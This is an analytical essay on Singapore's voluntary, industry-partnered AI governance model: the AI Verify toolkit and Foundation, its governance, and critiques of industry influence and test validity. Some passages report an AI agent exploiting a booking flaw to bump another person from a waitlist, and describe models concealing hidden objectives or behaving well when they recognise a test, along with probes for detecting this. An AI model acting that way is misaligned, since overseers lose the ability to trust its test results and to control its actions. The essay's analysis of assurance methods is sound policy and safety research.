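# Criticisms of Singapore's voluntary, industry-partnered AI governance model, as presented at Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG)

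## What Singapore presents at ATxSG, and the case officials make for it

Singapore has no general law on artificial intelligence. Its government publishes voluntary guidance for companies, offers them free software for testing their AI systems, and runs a foundation in which technology companies help develop that software. It announces much of this at Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG), an annual technology conference.

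The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organises ATxSG with Informa, a commercial events company, and with support from the Singapore Tourism Board. The conference combines two older events, the state's Smart Nation Innovation Week and Informa's ConnecTechAsia, as IMDA explained in *Singapore to host largest tech event since reopening of its borders*. It still has two parts, a trade exhibition called ATxEnterprise and a political summit called ATxSummit. The organisers planned 700 exhibitors and 450 speakers for ATxEnterprise in 2026, according to AAP's *ATxSummit 2026 Brings Global Leaders to Singapore to Chart AI's Future*. At ATxSummit, which IMDA hosts, ministers speak at an invitation-only plenary and officials meet companies at private roundtables.

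IMDA both promotes Singapore's digital industry and regulates telecommunications, media and, as the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the handling of personal data. It belongs to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), whose minister, Josephine Teo, spoke at ATxSG every year from 2023 to 2026.

### Guidance, a toolkit and a foundation

The government first issued guidance, releasing a Model AI Governance Framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 and a second edition there a year later. That edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), starts from two principles: decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be "human-centric". Its advice covers who inside a company is responsible for its AI, how much a human should be involved in a decision, how to manage data and models,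 and what to tell customers and others. It advises companies to match these measures to the stakes, taking more care with an automated medical diagnosis than with a product recommendation. PDPC describes the document as "living and voluntary" and warns that following it does not exempt anyone from existing law.

Two companion frameworks followed. The framework for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) came out during ATxSG in May 2024 and has nine "dimensions" for policymakers to weigh together. The framework for AI agents, which can act for a user by making a payment or changing a customer database, came out at Davos in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the ministry's main advice, which is to limit in advance what an agent can reach and do, require human approval at significant points, test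 agents, control which services they can use, and train the people who work with them. The law firm Bird & Bird told clients in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that compliance is voluntary, though organisations stay legally accountable for what their agents do.

In *Governing intelligence* (2025), legal scholars Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde class Singapore's approach as "quasi-regulation", meaning that the government influences how businesses behave without writing formal rules.

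AI Verify, the second part of the model, turns some of the guidance into checks that a company can run. Teo launched it as a pilot in May 2022. EDB (2022), the government's investment promotion agency, said the launch took place at Davos, while Teo later said it took place at ATxSG. IMDA's fact sheet, which accompanies Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023), explains how the toolkit works. A company installs it on its own systems, so the model under test stays in-house. The company runs technical tests for fairness (whether the model treats groups of people differently), explainability (what drives its outputs) and robustness (whether it copes with unexpected inputs). It also records process checks on how it builds and manages the system, which cover these three principles and eight others, including safety, accountability and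 human oversight. The toolkit compiles the results into a report, and the company decides whether to show it to anyone.

The 2023 version of AI Verify could test common classification and regression models, such as those that sort loan applicants or predict prices, on most tabular and image data, but not chatbots. IMDA attached a disclaimer that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. At ATxSG in 2024, Teo introduced Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that runs benchmarks on language models and the applications built on them. It also supports red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A year later, IMDA extended the AI Verify framework to cover risks such as invented facts, toxic output and leaks of personal data.

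The third part is the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA, which Teo launched at ATxSG on 7 June 2023. IMDA published AI Verify's code at the same time so that anyone could use or improve it. The Foundation began with more than 50 general members and seven premier members. The premier members, including Google, Microsoft and IMDA itself, steer the toolkit's development. Teo explained the reason in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2023), saying that developers and researchers outside government had expertise that would produce better tests, and that "effective safeguards will take time and good research to discover".

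### The announcements of May 2026

At ATxSummit on 20 May 2026, the government presented investment deals and governance documents together. A single IMDA press release, *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026), covers most of what follows.

- OpenAI signed a memorandum with MDDI for a programme named "OpenAI for Singapore" and committed more than S$300 million to it. The money is for applied AI, training and wider access.
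- Google agreed a National AI Partnership with MDDI, covering public uses of AI, workforce skills and security.
- NVIDIA announced a research lab in Singapore, its second research presence in the Asia-Pacific region, for AI in robots and other machines and for cheaper computation.
- IMDA and two public partners will open a testbed in the Punggol district later in 2026, where companies such as Grab and DHL can run delivery, cleaning and security robots in public spaces. An exemption under the Active Mobility Act makes this possible.
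- IMDA updated the framework for AI agents, four months after its launch, with feedback from over 50 organisations and more than ten new case studies.
- Google, IMDA and two other government bodies published a white paper on agents that operate computers, based on trials they had run together since August 2025.

At the summit, Teo also updated the National AI Strategy, which dates from 2019 and was last fully revised in December 2023. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) has ten priorities. Most concern adoption, including AI "missions" in manufacturing, finance, healthcare and connectivity, more computing capacity, and more skilled people. EDB reported a target of helping 10,000 smaller firms over three years. One priority covers governance and would continue the existing approach, with closer risk management in each sector and better testing. Other announcements that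 week, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026), included a scheme to accredit AI testers, a case study on using the AI agent OpenClaw responsibly, and a discussion paper on who is legally responsible when an agent causes harm.

IMDA wrote in its press release that Singapore works with industry and researchers to "co-create governance frameworks" rather than "taking a top-down regulatory approach".

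### Why officials prefer to wait

Officials do not defend light regulation as good in itself, and some dislike the label. At Davos in January 2025, the journalist Haslinda Amin suggested to Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, that Singapore was "pretty relaxed" about regulation. "I must correct that," Gan answered, according to MTI's *Transcript of DPM Gan Kim Yong's Dialogue, "Leaving Asia's Comfort Zone"* (2025), and pointed to "quite an elaborate code of conduct". He then claimed "a very light touch in terms of regulation" for sandboxes, where companies try out new technology while officials watch, arguing that "you really don't know how to regulate it before the technology is mature".

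Manoj Harjani, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (2025), later applied the phrase to Singapore's approach as a whole, which goes further than Gan did. Still, the reason Gan gave applies beyond sandboxes, and officials have used it for AI in general. In slides that the international standards committee JTC 1 (2023) posted, IMDA's Lee Wan Sie wrote that the field was young and moving fast, so it was "premature to impose hard regulations".

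In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2024), delivered at ATxSG on 31 May, Teo said Singapore had no overarching AI law and "no immediate plans" for one, partly because existing laws already cover some of the harms, whether or not AI caused them. She treated preventing harm through better design as a separate problem, and compared AI to early cars. Speed limits, seatbelts and airbags now work together to protect people on the road, but when cars were first sold to a mass market "we didn't understand all the risks", let alone which measures would reduce them. Teo argued that research into safety measures for AI would in time give new laws a basis "grounded on evidence".

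In February 2026 she went further, arguing in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) that a badly aimed requirement may slow innovation and, worse, can give citizens "a false promise" that the state has protected them when it has not. This is probably the officials' best argument, because it should worry even people who don't care about the industry's growth. If companies can satisfy a rule on paper while the harm continues, the public becomes less wary but no safer. The same reasoning applies to voluntary tests, though, since a reassuring report from a toolkit can mislead people as easily as a statute can.

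Teo's car comparison also leaves out the risk that road users bore while everyone else was learning. How much that matters depends on how long the learning takes and whether rules follow. Gan has said that they will. In April 2026, in MTI's *Transcript of Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Trade and Industry Gan* (2026), he explained that officials begin to write rules once practices in the sandboxes are "well-established", but he gave no date or test for when that happens. Still, waiting is less risky in Singapore than it would be in most countries. Allen and colleagues note that the government can legislate quickly when it thinks it must, with less opposition and delay than other legislatures face.

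Waiting to regulate makes sense only if someone is learning in the meantime, and officials rely on testing for this. A law that requires a hiring system to be fair is hard to enforce without an agreed way of measuring fairness. In the fact sheet that Microsoft carried, IMDA said that technical tools and standards "need to be ready before regulation can be effective", and described its own work on them as groundwork for future regulation. Teo told the 2024 conference that AI Verify, one of the first results of this work, was "by no means a perfect tool" but did "fill a gap between being worried and actually doing something about it".

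Officials also see working with companies as serving the same end. When EDB reported the launch of AI Verify, it described the collaboration as a way to get rules that officials could implement and enforce. Allen and colleagues, drawing on work by the legal scholar Jerrold Soh, describe a similar process in which government and industry repeatedly revise the guidance together, and regulators come to understand the technology before they put anything into law. Officials also run their own trials, such as the one with Google, and Teo has argued that a government is better at regulating what it has done itself.

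She does expect some of this to become mandatory. In the February 2026 remarks, she drew a comparison with IKEA's product testing. Buyers can trust a couch because somebody has already jumped on it 25,000 times, a test they couldn't reasonably be asked to run themselves. People who use AI are in the same position, she argued, so policymakers have to work out where to make requirements mandatory and where industry can organise itself. "We're not there yet," she said of users being able to simply rely on such assurance.

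The remaining argument is about Singapore's size. Two days before ATxSummit, Teo told an AI safety conference that Singapore does not build the most powerful AI models and cannot outspend the countries that do (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, 2026). It can offer a place where people trust the technology, so she called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". Elsewhere she has compared this to aviation, saying that Singapore makes no aircraft but could not run a great airport without caring how others build and maintain them.

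Singapore's small market also gives it reason to avoid rules that no other country has. The domestic market alone "may not warrant so much attention" from leading companies, Teo conceded in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026* (2026). She said international rules "will take time to form", and until then Singapore would set expectations, watch how they worked in practice and adjust them. Singapore has therefore tried to make its tools fit other countries' standards. IMDA designed AI Verify to be consistent with principles from the EU and the OECD. In 2025 it also matched the extended framework, point by point, with that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Teo's *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025* (2025), this would make it easier for a business active in both countries to meet its obligations in each.

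This is a good argument for making tools compatible but a weaker one for keeping them voluntary, since a binding law could refer to the same standards. Allen and colleagues suggest another motive, which is that soft law and technical standards help a small state keep a stable position between the United States and China, whose rivalry extends to technology rules. Officials mention this motive less.

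Critics can accept much of this case, including the danger of writing rules too early, and still object to the model. They disagree with officials about how much influence technology companies gain by helping to write the guidance and build the tests, and about how much a good test result is worth. They also object that no company has to follow the frameworks or run the tests.

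## Whether partnership with technology companies gives them too much influence

Critics of close ties between regulators and companies usually speak of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from companies' influence on policymakers. This excludes bad rules that officials write without industry influence and good rules that companies persuade them to adopt. They consider some industry participation inevitable and even desirable, especially in AI, where regulators need technical knowledge that companies have.

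"Influence" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. It may mean only that officials consult companies, which a list of participants is enough to show. Whether that is a problem depends mostly on whom else they consult.

Officials may also share the companies' outlook. Wei and colleagues describe "cultural capture", in which officials favour people from their own circles or people they admire, and "agenda-setting", in which companies influence which problems get discussed. Officials who talk like executives may have reached the same view by themselves, so a critic would need evidence that the view came from the companies or that officials shut out people who disagreed.

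Officials may also change a rule because a company asked them to. To prove this, a critic would need an earlier draft, the company's request, a later draft that makes the requested change, and some reason to think the public lost out.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture. They include consortia that set standards without other affected groups and governments that repeat industry's framing, both of which sound much like Singapore's model. The researchers recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Two people read each article, and before comparing notes they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Whether an event counts is therefore often a matter of judgement. Three-quarters of the articles came from searches for news about AI policy in the US, the EU and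 the UK, and the researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The list could guide a similar study of Singapore, which has not yet been done.

### Who has a vote in the Foundation

Companies have their most formal role in the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA owns outright, according to AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation*. At the launch, TechNode Global listed seven founding premier members: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company set up by the state investor Temasek. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* now lists nine premier members. Aicadium is no longer among them, and Amazon's cloud business AWS, Dell and the AI testing company Resaro have joined.

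The AI Verify Foundation's membership charter lets each premier member appoint one representative to a Governing Committee, which guides the Foundation's strategy and sets the direction of its product roadmap. The committee aims for consensus, but if it votes, each of these representatives has one vote and general members have none. The committee keeps its proceedings confidential unless it decides otherwise.

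With nine premier members, IMDA holds one vote in nine. Six representatives are enough to form a quorum or amend the charter, so the companies could in principle outvote the agency or change the charter over its objection. The risk is probably limited, because IMDA still owns the Foundation and could presumably overrule the committee, though doing so would annoy the partners whose help it wants. According to a footnote to the charter, premier and general members are partners by contract and have none of the rights that company law gives to the members of a company. Officials also provide some of the Foundation's leadership. Lee Wan Sie, who argued on IMDA's behalf in 2023 that hard regulation was premature, was the Foundation's executive director by May 2026, when MLex reported on a panel at which Lee spoke.

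The committee's remit is also narrower than its name suggests, since under the charter it covers the Foundation's strategy, tools and membership but not legislation. However, besides writing software, the Foundation developed the 2024 framework for generative AI jointly with IMDA. IMDA has also described testing tools as groundwork for later regulation, and whoever decides what a fairness test measures has some say in what a later fairness rule can require. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed about US policy worried about this kind of influence more than any other. Agenda-setting, which includes companies' ability to set default standards and metrics, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews.

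Some members openly expect this sort of influence. In AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*, the advisory firm BGA welcomes a chance for companies "to shape the way AI technologies, testing, and regulation are co-developed", and the bank DBS hopes to "help shape the emerging initiatives". These promotional statements don't show that either company has shaped policy, but they do suggest that members see the Foundation as more than a software project.

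Resaro's position is the most awkward because its business is testing other companies' AI systems. Resaro says it has contributed new testing algorithms to AI Verify and was a design partner for Project Moonshot, the toolkit for language models. It also votes on the roadmap of the AI Verify Foundation, which has set up a scheme to accredit testing firms. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, it will keep refining the accreditation criteria with industry. The charter does not list accreditation among the committee's duties, and there is no sign that Resaro has influenced the criteria in its own favour. But the charter contains no conflict-of-interest rule, and an ordinary one would still be worth having.

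### Who is missing

No premier member represents consumers, workers or the people AI systems make decisions about. The general members are more varied, and not all of them side with AI developers. Most of those with published statements are technology companies, banks, consultancies and trade bodies, but there are also a public hospital, a polytechnic and several non-profits, including the research group FAR.AI, Concordia AI and Fidutam, which wants young people's views to be heard. Three music industry bodies have also joined, and they press for copyright protection that AI developers often resist.

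None of the statements comes from a trade union or a consumer association. The closest is from FairPrice Group, a supermarket business that belongs to Singapore's labour movement, but its call for "fair and practical frameworks" reads like any other retailer's statement. The AI Verify Foundation describes its community as "AI owners, solution providers, users, and policymakers". "Users" seems to mean organisations that deploy AI rather than the public, because the Foundation's FAQ refers to developers and users who must show that "their AI systems" are safe.

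The gap goes back to the toolkit's design. The FAQ lists ten participants that IMDA consulted when it first developed AI Verify, including AWS, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines, two banks and X0PA.AI, which sells hiring software. It makes sense to ask a company like X0PA.AI how to test hiring software, but job applicants have a different view of what can go wrong, and the FAQ lists nobody who represented them.

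The charter lets the committee's chair appoint further representatives, who could come from a union or a consumer group, but they would not have a vote.

### An agency with two jobs

IMDA both promotes the digital industry and regulates parts of it, and it treats these jobs as compatible. The web page carrying IMDA's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) describes the agency's aim as a regulator as "a vibrant business environment where businesses thrive and consumer interests are protected". Often both are possible, but the two goals can conflict. Wei and colleagues give as one example of a captured outcome an agency with a dual mandate that achieves only half of it.

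In May 2026 IMDA's parent ministry signed partnerships with Google, a premier member of the Foundation, and OpenAI, a general member. This could create a conflict of interest, because an official who found a serious fault in either company's products would have to raise it with a partner whose investment the ministry had just celebrated. The Foundation's sandbox, which introduces companies that deploy generative AI to specialist testers, is a small example of how partnership can favour companies. Sector regulators may observe the tests, but according to the FAQ, a participant that does not want them involved can avoid them. Officials may well have judged that companies would otherwise stay away, but as a result regulators may learn least about the systems whose owners are most nervous about oversight.

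The sharpest published criticism of Singapore's closeness to business is more about the state's own interests than the Foundation. It appeared in *A Difficult Act to Maintain* (Issues in Science and Technology, autumn 2025) as a reply to Manoj Harjani's article on Singapore's regulation. The writer directs the Centre for Digital Law at Singapore Management University, as Jason Grant Allen did when he and his colleagues published *Governing intelligence* in January 2025.

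The director argues that the usual reasons for light regulation, flexibility and innovation, hide "a political and economic settlement". Singapore depends on flows of data, capital and computing power that it does not control, and voluntary rules reassure the foreign investors and companies behind those flows. The director also disputes the premise that innovation needs protecting from government, since American defence spending and East Asian industrial policy did much to build the AI industry. On this view, soft regulation is a choice to let private companies build most of the infrastructure. Singapore may therefore need to reconsider how much freedom it gives technology firms and harden the rules sector by sector as AI spreads.

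The reply does not use the word "capture" or accuse any company of asking for anything. If the director is right, Singapore's government wants light rules for its own reasons, and would want them even if Google and Microsoft had never joined a committee. Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, a policy that suits industry but does not result from its influence is not capture. The public could still lose just as much from such a policy, and putting a consumer group on the Governing Committee would do little to prevent that.

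### The draft that went to Meta, IBM and Google

The clearest report of companies seeing a draft in private concerns the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Singapore belongs. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions*, published in October 2023, described a confidential draft of ASEAN's guide to AI ethics and governance that the news agency had seen. Three sources told Reuters that ASEAN was circulating the draft to technology companies for feedback, and that Meta, IBM and Google had received it. The draft guide was voluntary and, unlike the EU's proposed law, did not label any uses of AI unacceptable. According to the full report in iTnews Asia's *Southeast Asia eyes business friendly hands-off AI rules*, an IBM executive was pleased that the guide matched other leading frameworks, such as the voluntary one from the US standards institute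 NIST. Meta and Google did not respond to requests for comment.

The guide is ASEAN's, not Singapore's, although Allen and colleagues see Singapore's influence in it. The report shows that some large companies saw a draft before release while the public did not, but it doesn't show what they asked for or whether ASEAN changed anything before releasing the guide in February 2024. The draft already had its business-friendly features when it circulated, so comments on it cannot have produced them, though earlier conversations might have.

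In *ASEAN's Approach to AI Governance*, Grace Yuehan Wang, a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics, concluded that the guide put the region's own development first and was neutral between the great powers. Wang noted that no Chinese company was publicly known to have received the draft, although China is ASEAN's largest trading partner, and suggested that worries about data security might explain this. Wang raised a concern about which companies ASEAN consulted but did not suggest that the American ones dictated the text.

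### How far the evidence goes

Officials have good reason to consult companies, which hold the systems and much of the expertise. As the Foundation's FAQ puts it, "We cannot develop AI testing alone." *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper on technology regulation, warns that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies, which are not disinterested. But the paper addresses this warning to lawmakers who rush to regulate. It sees capture as a particular danger wherever technology moves fast and industry knows more than the state, and binding rules would not remove that danger.

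The Foundation also publishes its code under an open licence, so outsiders can inspect its tests and build better ones. This is a good safeguard against secretly rigged tests but a weaker one against missing tests, because the code doesn't show which ideas the committee rejected. Singapore has also shown, with its 2019 law on online falsehoods, that it will impose binding rules on technology firms when it wants to, so the government is not powerless against the companies it consults.

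Singapore clearly consults industry, and the consultation is lopsided, because large companies vote on the tools while the people those tools should protect have no voting representative. There is also decent evidence that officials and companies share an outlook. Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* quotes Josephine Teo as saying that safety is "not viewed as a brake on innovation", and most of the Foundation's members would readily agree. But officials probably did not get this outlook from the companies. Singapore published its first voluntary framework four years before the Foundation existed, and Allen and colleagues trace the approach to a much older habit of governing by consensus with business. The country's economic interests explain the outlook at least as well as lobbying does.

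There is no known case of Singapore weakening a rule because a member of the Foundation asked. This is only weak evidence in the model's favour, because the committee meets in private and a voluntary system has few rules to weaken. If companies did have too much influence, the most likely result would be that nobody proposed a binding rule, so there would be no drafts to compare. The experts in the study by Wei and colleagues named absent or weak regulation among their main fears about capture. In the EU, by contrast, there were drafts to compare, and Birhane and colleagues reported that the code of practice for general-purpose AI became weaker at each stage of drafting, until its human rights protections were optional.

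Singapore could make a similar check possible without passing a law, by publishing the comments from outside organisations that IMDA drew on when it revised its framework for AI agents in May 2026. Readers could then compare the comments with both versions of the framework to see what changed and who had asked for it.

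## How much a passed test proves

Even if technology companies had no say in AI Verify's design, people could read too much into a good result. Anyone relying on one needs to know whether the test measured the right property, whether its inputs resembled real use, whether the tester was competent and independent, and whether a bad result has consequences. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't ensure the others, since an expert can test for the wrong property and a well-designed test can produce a report that nobody outside the company reads.

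Officials don't claim that passing proves a system safe. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* warns that AI Verify does not guarantee that the systems it tests will be "completely safe or be free from risks or biases". MDDI's 2022 launch announcement, *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, described the toolkit as a way for developers to test their own systems and validate their claims about them. But customers may not see the warning, because someone who hears that a company used a government toolkit has little reason to look for a disclaimer.

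### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose a company asks its customer-service chatbot 300 questions, drawn independently from the same mix that customers will ask, and none of the answers is harmful. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer to each question with probability *p*, the chance of 300 harmless answers is (1 − *p*)^300. At *p* = 1% that chance is just under 5%, so the company can rule out a failure rate much above 1% with 95% confidence. When no answer is harmful, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same bound, here 3/300.

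The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million conversations. A shop might accept that many wrong answers about opening hours, but a hospital could not accept that many about drug doses. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure.

Even the 1% bound depends on assumptions. If the company wrote only 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, and the chatbot treats all versions of a question alike, the company has in effect run 30 tests and the bound is about 10%. If whoever scores the answers misses half of the harmful ones, the bound roughly doubles. If all 300 questions were in English but a tenth of the customers write in Malay, the chatbot could pass every test and still fail in every Malay conversation, which could bring its overall failure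 rate to nearly 11%.

Singapore has worked on the language problem. According to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, it helped lead a joint exercise in which the international network of AI safety institutes tested language models in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu, to see whether safeguards developed mainly in English still worked. In November 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together more than 50 people from nine countries to test four models for cultural bias. This work helps evaluators write better tests, but a company still has to find out what its own customers ask.

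A failed test is much easier to interpret than a passed one. One harmful answer proves that a chatbot can give harmful answers, but a red team that finds nothing may have been unlucky, unskilled or short of time. Testing tools are therefore more useful for finding faults than for certifying that there are none.

### What the toolkit measures

Around the beginning of 2024, AI Verify was at version 0.10 and had only seven algorithmic tests, three for explainability and two each for fairness and robustness. It did not support language models, and one company that tried it during the beta phase had trouble testing a human resources chatbot. The project had 14 active contributors on GitHub, which is few for a project meant to draw on expertise from around the world.

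There was also no generally accepted baseline for the results. A fairness test can show that a model rejects one group of loan applicants more often than another, but AI Verify sets no ethical standards, so the company or readers of its results have to decide how large a difference is too large. For each process check, the company answers yes, no or not applicable and cites documents as evidence. This can establish that the company has a procedure for, say, telling users about a system's limits, but not that users understand them.

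IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation have since filled the most obvious gap, the testing of language models, with Project Moonshot and the 2025 extension of the testing framework. The foundation said at Moonshot's launch that companies can use it before and after they release an application. Separate voluntary testing guides, called "starter kits", followed in January 2026 for applications built on language models and in October 2026 for AI agents.

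The agent kit addresses a weakness of tests that look only at final answers, which can miss damage an agent does while completing its task. When IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, launched the kit, he cited recent cases, including an agent that was asked to book a gym class and exploited a flaw in the booking system to remove somebody else from the waiting list. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed, what it decided, and whether it respected its permissions. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) adds that the method ends with continuous monitoring and retesting, which matters because a test result can go out of date as soon as a company changes its system.

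### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Singapore has also tried testing products that companies actually use. In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to develop good practice and create a market for outside testers. The pilot matched companies that deploy generative AI with specialist testing firms. By May it had paired 17 deployers with 16 testers, according to the Foundation. TechNode Global reported that the deployers came from ten industries, including finance and healthcare. The first starter kit drew on what the participants learned.

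One lesson, EDB reported, was that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. This is slightly awkward for a government that gives away testing software, because a small company can install a free toolkit but may have nobody who can tell whether it is running the right tests.

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. It now also covers agents and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read. Techgoondu (2025) reported the hope that companies would help start "soft" standards that formal ones could later build on. By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, and some of the applications carried real risks. AI Verify Foundation lists a chatbot that advises junior doctors at Changi General Hospital on diagnosis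 and dosing, and another that gives emotional support to children. The testing firm Vulcan tested a Thai bank group's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. This test reflected real use in a way that the 300 English questions did not.

Thirty applications in 15 months is a small number, and companies volunteer for the sandbox, so it probably attracts those that already take testing seriously. The number of applications tested also doesn't show how they behaved afterwards.

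### Properties that behaviour cannot reveal

Better samples and better testers would fix many of these problems, but not the one Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. Governments increasingly want evidence that an advanced AI model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control, and cannot contribute to a catastrophe. Evaluators mostly look for this evidence in the model's behaviour. But a model that conceals a hidden objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model without one. More tests would tighten the bound on the failure rate in the chatbot example, but they would not help here because both models would pass all of them.

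The paper then compares the access that different rules assume with the access that outside evaluators get. It ranks access on five levels, from lowest to highest: putting questions to a model, reading its documentation, seeing some of its internal activity, full access, and inspection by the state. When a rule calls for evidence that requires more access than evaluators normally have, Seth and Sankarapu call the difference an "audit gap". They found a gap for at least some kinds of claim in nearly all of the 21 laws, frameworks and codes they examined. They expect the gap to last because companies want to release products quickly, countries want to stay competitive, and testing a model's behaviour is easier than studying what happens inside it.

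Singapore's framework rates best of the 21. Seth and Sankarapu call AI Verify "the strongest positive analog" because outsiders can check its main claims, such as those about bias and robustness to specified inputs, by observing behaviour. They mark it down only for hidden objectives and deception, which it does not directly measure. This seems a little harsh, because they define a gap as existing when a framework's evidence requires access that testers lack, and AI Verify requires only evidence that testers can get. The criticism is better read as a warning against treating an AI Verify report as proof of something that was never tested.

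That warning matters more now that Singapore is writing guidance for agents. A tester who follows the new starter kit and studies an agent's logs can catch it exceeding its permissions, but would miss an agent that behaves well only because it has recognised the test. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models distinguished tests from real deployment.

Their remedy does not begin with new legal duties for developers. They want governments to state plainly which claims behavioural tests can support, and they want AI developers to extend the access that they already give some evaluators voluntarily before a model's release. Evaluators would then examine three kinds of internal evidence:

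- A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for signs of something, such as deception, in a model's internal activity. In one study that the paper cites, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%.
- Activation patching replaces part of that activity with activity from a different input, to find out which components produce a behaviour.
- A before-and-after comparison checks whether the relevant internal structure appeared during safety training.

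An outside verifier would repeat the developer's analysis in a secure computing environment, against minimum thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and some patching are practical today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but that the full procedure is not yet practical for the largest models. They also take seriously the objection that a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies deception, which could make the new evidence as fragile as the old. They answer that three independent methods are less likely to mislead in the same way, and that if the methods can't be made reliable, governments should ask developers for narrower claims.

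A voluntary remedy suits Singapore's approach, but Singapore could not carry it out alone. A local company that rents its model from a foreign developer usually can't examine the model's internals, and neither can the testing firm it hires, so the developer would have to agree to give them access.

### How specialists fare

Assurance is hard even for people who do it full-time, as reviews of one leading developer suggest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The company listed as one limitation that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

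METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A simple pass mark would not show that they accepted the conclusion while doubting much of the evidence for it.

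The terms of the review also show how difficult independence is. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers know this only because METR disclosed it. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk from AI that automates AI research. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so. The reviewers again agreed that the risk was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

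Most of the applications in Singapore's sandbox pose nothing like these risks, and a tester can learn a great deal about a careers chatbot without asking whether it has secret aims. But anyone judging a test result still needs to know what the tester was allowed to see and who could have stopped publication.

### Accrediting the testers

Singapore's main answer to doubts about testers is the AI Verify Foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which Teo announced on 18 May 2026, the same week as ATxSummit. According to EDB (2026), the Foundation introduced the programme because nobody had clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm, so businesses struggled to identify a capable one. Teo said the scheme should set standards and uphold confidence in the testers, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026).

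The programme has since opened, and on 14 October 2026 Ng named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five were among the six firms that the Foundation had named in May as interested. Accreditation lasts a year, and Ng stressed that it covers specific testing skills and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, AsiaOne reported.

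The programme does address whether testing firms are competent. Before the launch, AI Verify Foundation said it would check each testing service that a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the starter kit for language-model applications. It would also look at the firm's track record, finances and capacity. A firm has to apply again after 12 months, so it can't rely on an old assessment for long. The programme also helps testers a little with measuring the right property, since the starter kits include guidance on how to identify an application's risks before choosing tests.

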